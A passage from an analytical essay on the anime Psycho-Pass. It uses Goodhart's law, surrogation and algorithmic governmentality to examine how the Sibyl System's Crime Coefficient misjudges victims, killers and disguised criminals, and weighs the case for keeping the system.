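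Cervelli argues that the citizens have suspended critical thought and live in a kind of permanent present, which he calls "presentism", a term from the French historian François Hartog. They repeat their assigned roles and can't imagine things being different. His objection is the one that gets stronger as the test improves, because better advice gives people less reason to question Sibyl and so less practice at it. In episode 17, Kogami alludes to the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's work on risk and adds that people did notice the dangers of depending on something so convenient, but pretended they hadn't in order to stay sane.

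The assessment didn't cause all of this. The ban on history was a separate policy, as was the closing of the universities, which sent Kogami's old teacher, the psychologist Joji Saiga, to live in the mountains. A different government could run the same test and leave the history departments open. But the dependence would remain, and it matters most if the test is imperfect. As with the Crime Coefficient, many mistakes would go unseen, since someone with a bad grade for medicine never becomes a doctor. The easiest mistakes to discover would be A grades given to people who then failed, but somebody would still have to think of blaming Sibyl.

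## Where does the score part from what it is meant to measure?

Wrong aptitude grades are hard to spot, but in several first-season cases a Hue or a Crime Coefficient is clearly misleading about someone. Some of these are simple misjudgements. In others, people found a way to get a good reading that had little to do with being healthy or harmless.

The second problem is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). The more familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* explains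 that people change their behaviour in response to the measure, whether they set the target or have to meet it. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more. When the teacher makes questions count towards the grade, the class starts asking questions that get in the way of learning.

Plain measurement error can arise without anyone trying to get a good reading. A bathroom scale can be two kilos out in a house where nobody cares about their weight. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) has a formula that helps to distinguish this kind of error from Goodhart's law, G = M + ξ, where G is the goal, M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For Sibyl, G might be how healthy and harmless a person is, and M how clear the reading is. Under Goodhart's law, people's efforts to raise M make the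 discrepancy worse. In what the paper calls the strong case, G sinks to its minimum while M keeps rising.

The border isn't perfectly sharp. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, as distinguished by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In the first, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will end up with some bad ones, even if nobody has cheated. In the second, the correlation breaks down at extreme values. In the third, changing the measure does nothing for the goal. In the fourth, somebody deliberately games the measure. For the cases in the series, it is enough to ask whether the reading would still have been wrong if nobody had been trying to influence it.

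### The hostage and Makishima

The woman kidnapped in the first episode gets a high score because she is terrified. According to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient*, the coefficient of the hostage, Chika Shimazu, rises from 110 to 162.9 and is over 300 by the time Kogami aims at her. Her kidnapper, Nobuo Okura, also reads over 300 when Kogami kills him, so at their highest readings Sibyl puts them in the same category. Ginoza stuns her even after Tsunemori has calmed her down.

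The reading may have been right about those few minutes, since someone in a panic can hurt people. But a Dominator can kill a person over a temporary condition. Killing her would only have made sense if she were going to stay dangerous, and she later recovered in therapy.

Makishima shows the opposite error, since he is a murderer whose Hue would place him among the safest people in Tokyo. He is criminally asymptomatic and does nothing to deceive the scanners. In episode 11 he tells Tsunemori that his Psycho-Pass has always been "pure white", as Cervelli quotes him, and he supposes that his body must be affirming his actions as those of "a good and sound man".

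If Makishima has explained himself correctly, the scan measured both people's mental states accurately, since Shimazu was deeply troubled and he wasn't. The mistake is inferring how dangerous people are from how troubled they are, and a more sensitive scanner wouldn't correct it. This would explain how the same scanner can judge a victim dangerous and a killer safe, but it can't be the full explanation, because relaxed Enforcers still read as dangerous.

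People like Makishima are rare, and the error might not matter much if the police had some other way to act. A detective today who saw a man commit murder wouldn't let him go just because a database listed him as harmless. When Tsunemori sees Makishima commit murder, her weapon's trigger stays locked because his score is low.

### The drone factory

At the Hachioji drone plant in episode 3, people do have a reason to influence the reading. The workers debug dangerous machines and live on site with no outside connection, because the plant is kept offline to guard against hackers. A drone has just torn one of them apart, the third such death in a year, and the manager, Kuraudo Goda, wants to call it an accident and resume production. According to The Mary Sue, Goda is satisfied as long as his workers pass a cursory Psycho-Pass exam.

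The men relieve their stress by beating up a colleague, Yuji Kanehara. The review blog Angry Anime Bitches calls this "a method of maintaining the Psycho-Passes of others". Goda knows about the beatings and tolerates them. He suggests that Sibyl may have sent Kanehara there to be the scapegoat, and Kogami replies that Goda must have been a perfect recommendation too. Goda's theory is convenient for him as a manager, but nothing in the episode confirms it.

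A manager might put up with the bullying because it can lower the plant's average stress level. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten workers each have a stress level of 50, and the bullying lowers nine of them to 40 and raises the tenth to 90. The average falls from 50 to 45, so the plant looks healthier than before.

The numbers in this example are accurate, and average stress has fallen. But a manager is supposed to want a workforce that is well and safe to work with, and one desperate man is probably more dangerous than ten moderately stressed ones. An alarm set at 80 would not have gone off for anyone before the bullying, but it would go off for one man now. The series doesn't establish that anyone judges Goda by an average, although Sibyl does average stress readings over city blocks.

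Kanehara pursues a clear Hue in much the same way as his colleagues. Masaoka finds in the scan records that Kanehara has changed shifts because of a cloudy reading, and that the reading improves after each "accident". Kanehara has been using the drones to kill the men who bully him, and the readings presumably improve because each death leaves him with one fewer tormentor. "Once you are gone, my Hue can be cleansed!" he shouts at Kogami and Tsunemori, as transcribed in the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Rearing Conventions*.

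In Sibyl's defence, a full scan does catch Kanehara. When the police run a communications cable into the plant so that their Dominators work, his coefficient is 265. Goda had refused to send the workers outside for a proper reading because it would have held up production, so he and the Ministry of Economy, which controls the plant, share some of the blame. But a scan would probably have found nothing wrong with the men who beat Kanehara, because the beatings kept their Hues clear.

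Eustress deficiency is also an example of Goodhart's law, in the form where a correlation fails at the extreme. A clear Hue correlates with good health until treatment has removed nearly all of a person's stress.

### The helmets and the crowd

According to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Sweet Poison*, the killer in episode 14 wears a helmet that copies the low reading of an innocent bystander, so he doesn't need to change his own state of mind. He kills the staff of a pharmacy and leaves with drugs, and his coefficient is too low to set off the alarm. Later he kills a woman named Hiroko Fuji with a hammer while a crowd looks on, with police drones and a scanner close by. Other men in similar helmets rob an armoured car.

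Kogami reasons that Fuji's killer must have had a motive, which leads the police to Junmei Ito, who had a grudge against her. The wiki records that Ito's helmet copies a coefficient of 32 from Tsunemori and 282.6 from Kogami. The helmet only works as a disguise near people with low coefficients, because a Dominator stuns at 282.6 and copying Kogami presumably makes Ito a legal target.

Such a helmet is valuable because a low coefficient is enough to clear the wearer with both the scanners and the police. It would hardly be worth building if the coefficient were only one piece of evidence among many.

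The drones may have made things worse. Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho-Pass Episode 14* (2013) describes them as questioning the attacker. A commenter replied that they were questioning Fuji, whose stress was rising as the man beat her, and the blogger accepted the correction. If the commenter is right, the scene repeats the hostage's problem from the first episode, because the machines respond to the victim's distress and ignore the man causing it.

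The onlookers stand and stare at the murder, and some of them film it. Lost in Anime compares them to deer that were raised without predators and have lost the instinct to fear wolves. Manheim calls it "surrogation" when managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and treat it as the thing itself. The crowd seems to have done this with the scanner, assuming that what they are watching can't be a murder because no alarm has sounded.

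Real crowds sometimes stand by and film too, so Sibyl may not be the only reason this crowd does. But the police, who are trained for violence, aren't much better prepared. Tsunemori says, "We lack any means to combat crimes like this".

In episode 15, footage of the helmet killings spreads online and more criminals get helmets. The public turns to bloodthirsty revenge in the name of self-defence, according to the Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Town Where Sulfur Falls*. This sudden swing from passivity to rioting makes some sense if people have always relied on scanners to identify who is dangerous, and so have had no practice in judging how much force a threat calls for. Makishima uses the riots to draw the police away from Nona Tower, where Sibyl is located.

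Later instalments by other writers show that a scan of the mind can miss a crime when the person committing it doesn't know what they are doing. In *Sinners of the System Case.2* (2019), written by Fukami, a military officer named Teppei Sugo drops chemical weapons on his own comrades in the belief that he is delivering aid. His mental state suffers only when he learns the truth. In the third season, a secret organisation called Bifrost uses vulnerable civilians, many of them immigrants, to carry out its crimes, and they barely know what they are part of. Their Hues never change, as Siddiqui points out, so Sibyl never detects them.

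### The person and the record

Siddiqui describes Sibyl as an expression of "algorithmic governmentality". This is Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns's term for governing by automatically collecting and analysing large amounts of data to anticipate people's behaviour and influence it in advance. On Siddiqui's account, Sibyl judges a "datafied" self, the version of a person that exists in the system, which can be quite different from the actual person. Ito's helmet is the extreme case, since the scanners read somebody else's datafied self.

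Siddiqui also draws on Mark Wood's work on the series, which uses John Cheney-Lippold's idea of "measurable types", data templates that limit who people can be. "Latent criminal" is a good example, and Okura, the kidnapper, shows how the label can affect someone. He tells Shimazu that he spent his whole life "walking on eggshells" until a single scanner flagged him. He says he will now never get a job or marry, so he may as well take whatever he wants.

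Okura's crime makes the scanner look right, although its verdict helped cause the crime. It is hard to tell how much the verdict contributed. Siddiqui thinks Okura was going to commit the crime anyway, and Okura says he had always wanted to. But anyone checking Sibyl's record would count his case as a correct prediction. Goodhart's law usually describes a measure becoming less accurate, but here acting on the measure may have made it look more accurate than it was.

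Siddiqui sees a similar circularity in predictive policing, the real-world use of statistics to estimate future crime. These tools blur the difference between arrests and offences in the data, so a prediction can confirm itself. Siddiqui adds that agencies often keep the tools secret, and that once automated systems identify poor people, they tend to trap them in vicious circles.

In episode 17, Kogami talks about risks that people pretend not to see. He first says that the government distributed the risks "so cleverly that no one was able to notice it", then corrects himself and says that people did notice. The first version fits cases like Shimazu's, because each citizen has only a small chance of being the next hostage with a bad reading, and a small chance is easy to ignore. The correction fits the factory better, because Kanehara's colleagues knew exactly whose suffering kept their Hues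 clear.

### The case for keeping Sibyl

None of this proves that Sibyl does more harm than good. Courts also convict innocent people and acquit murderers, yet few people think we should close them. A lot depends on how often Sibyl is wrong, and the series doesn't give an error rate. Crime has fallen sharply, and most citizens are apparently safe and content. Daniel Hourigan, who analysed the first two seasons, argues that this society is hard to call a traditional dystopia. As Siddiqui reports the argument, the system is oppressive but leaves people various liberal and consumer freedoms, and they live happily, at least on the surface.

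The crime figures may leave out some murders, since two killings at Goda's plant had been passed off as accidents before the police arrived. But hidden murders would have to be very common to cancel out such a large fall in crime, and the first season doesn't suggest that they are.

Sibyl also recruits people it cannot read. The offer to Makishima comes from Kasei, whose artificial body at that point holds the mind of Kozaburo Toma, the asymptomatic killer behind an earlier series of murders. Recruitment takes such people off the streets, and because there are so few of them, it might protect the public fairly well. But it doesn't fix the scan, and it gives murderers a share in judging everyone else. Aparisi-França objects that Sibyl contradicts itself by valuing these people for what their brains can contribute while judging everyone else by their criminal potential. Recruitment also fails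 whenever someone refuses, as Makishima does when he kills Toma and escapes.

In Ubukata's second season, Kirito Kamui has survived a plane crash because surgeons rebuilt him with parts from 184 other passengers. The scanners don't register him because Sibyl isn't equipped to judge someone who is several people at once. He forces Sibyl to judge itself, and it destroys those of its own brains that have an evil past. So Sibyl can correct itself, although Aparisi-França observes that it does so only under direct threat.

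By the last episode of the first season, Tsunemori knows about most of the failures the season has shown, but she still grants that "current society can't hold without Sibyl". The helmet killings support her view, because if people can watch a murder without recognising it, switching off the scanners tomorrow would be disastrous. But Sibyl probably caused much of that helplessness, so it doesn't deserve much credit for being indispensable.

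Tsunemori doesn't accept the arrangement as permanent. She tells Sibyl that the most demeaning thing anyone can do to the law is make one that isn't worth protecting, and that some day someone will come and turn off the power. She believes that people protect the law, rather than the other way round, and that the law is the accumulated feelings of everyone who has hated evil and looked for a right way to live. Siddiqui finds it ironic that Sibyl's law also runs on people's feelings, as approximated by algorithms. For Siddiqui, the difference is that Tsunemori's law requires effort from people, while Sibyl imposes its own on a passive population.

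Cervelli thinks Tsunemori's position is the most promising in the series, because she stays close enough to Sibyl to monitor it without being absorbed by it. Aparisi-França credits her with tempering the system but also holds her responsible for keeping it running, and doubts that Sibyl would let her live if she left the police with what she knows. Tsunemori doesn't say how people who have stopped noticing violence will learn to manage without the scanners. She trusts that they will always want a better society, and meanwhile keeps working as an Inspector.
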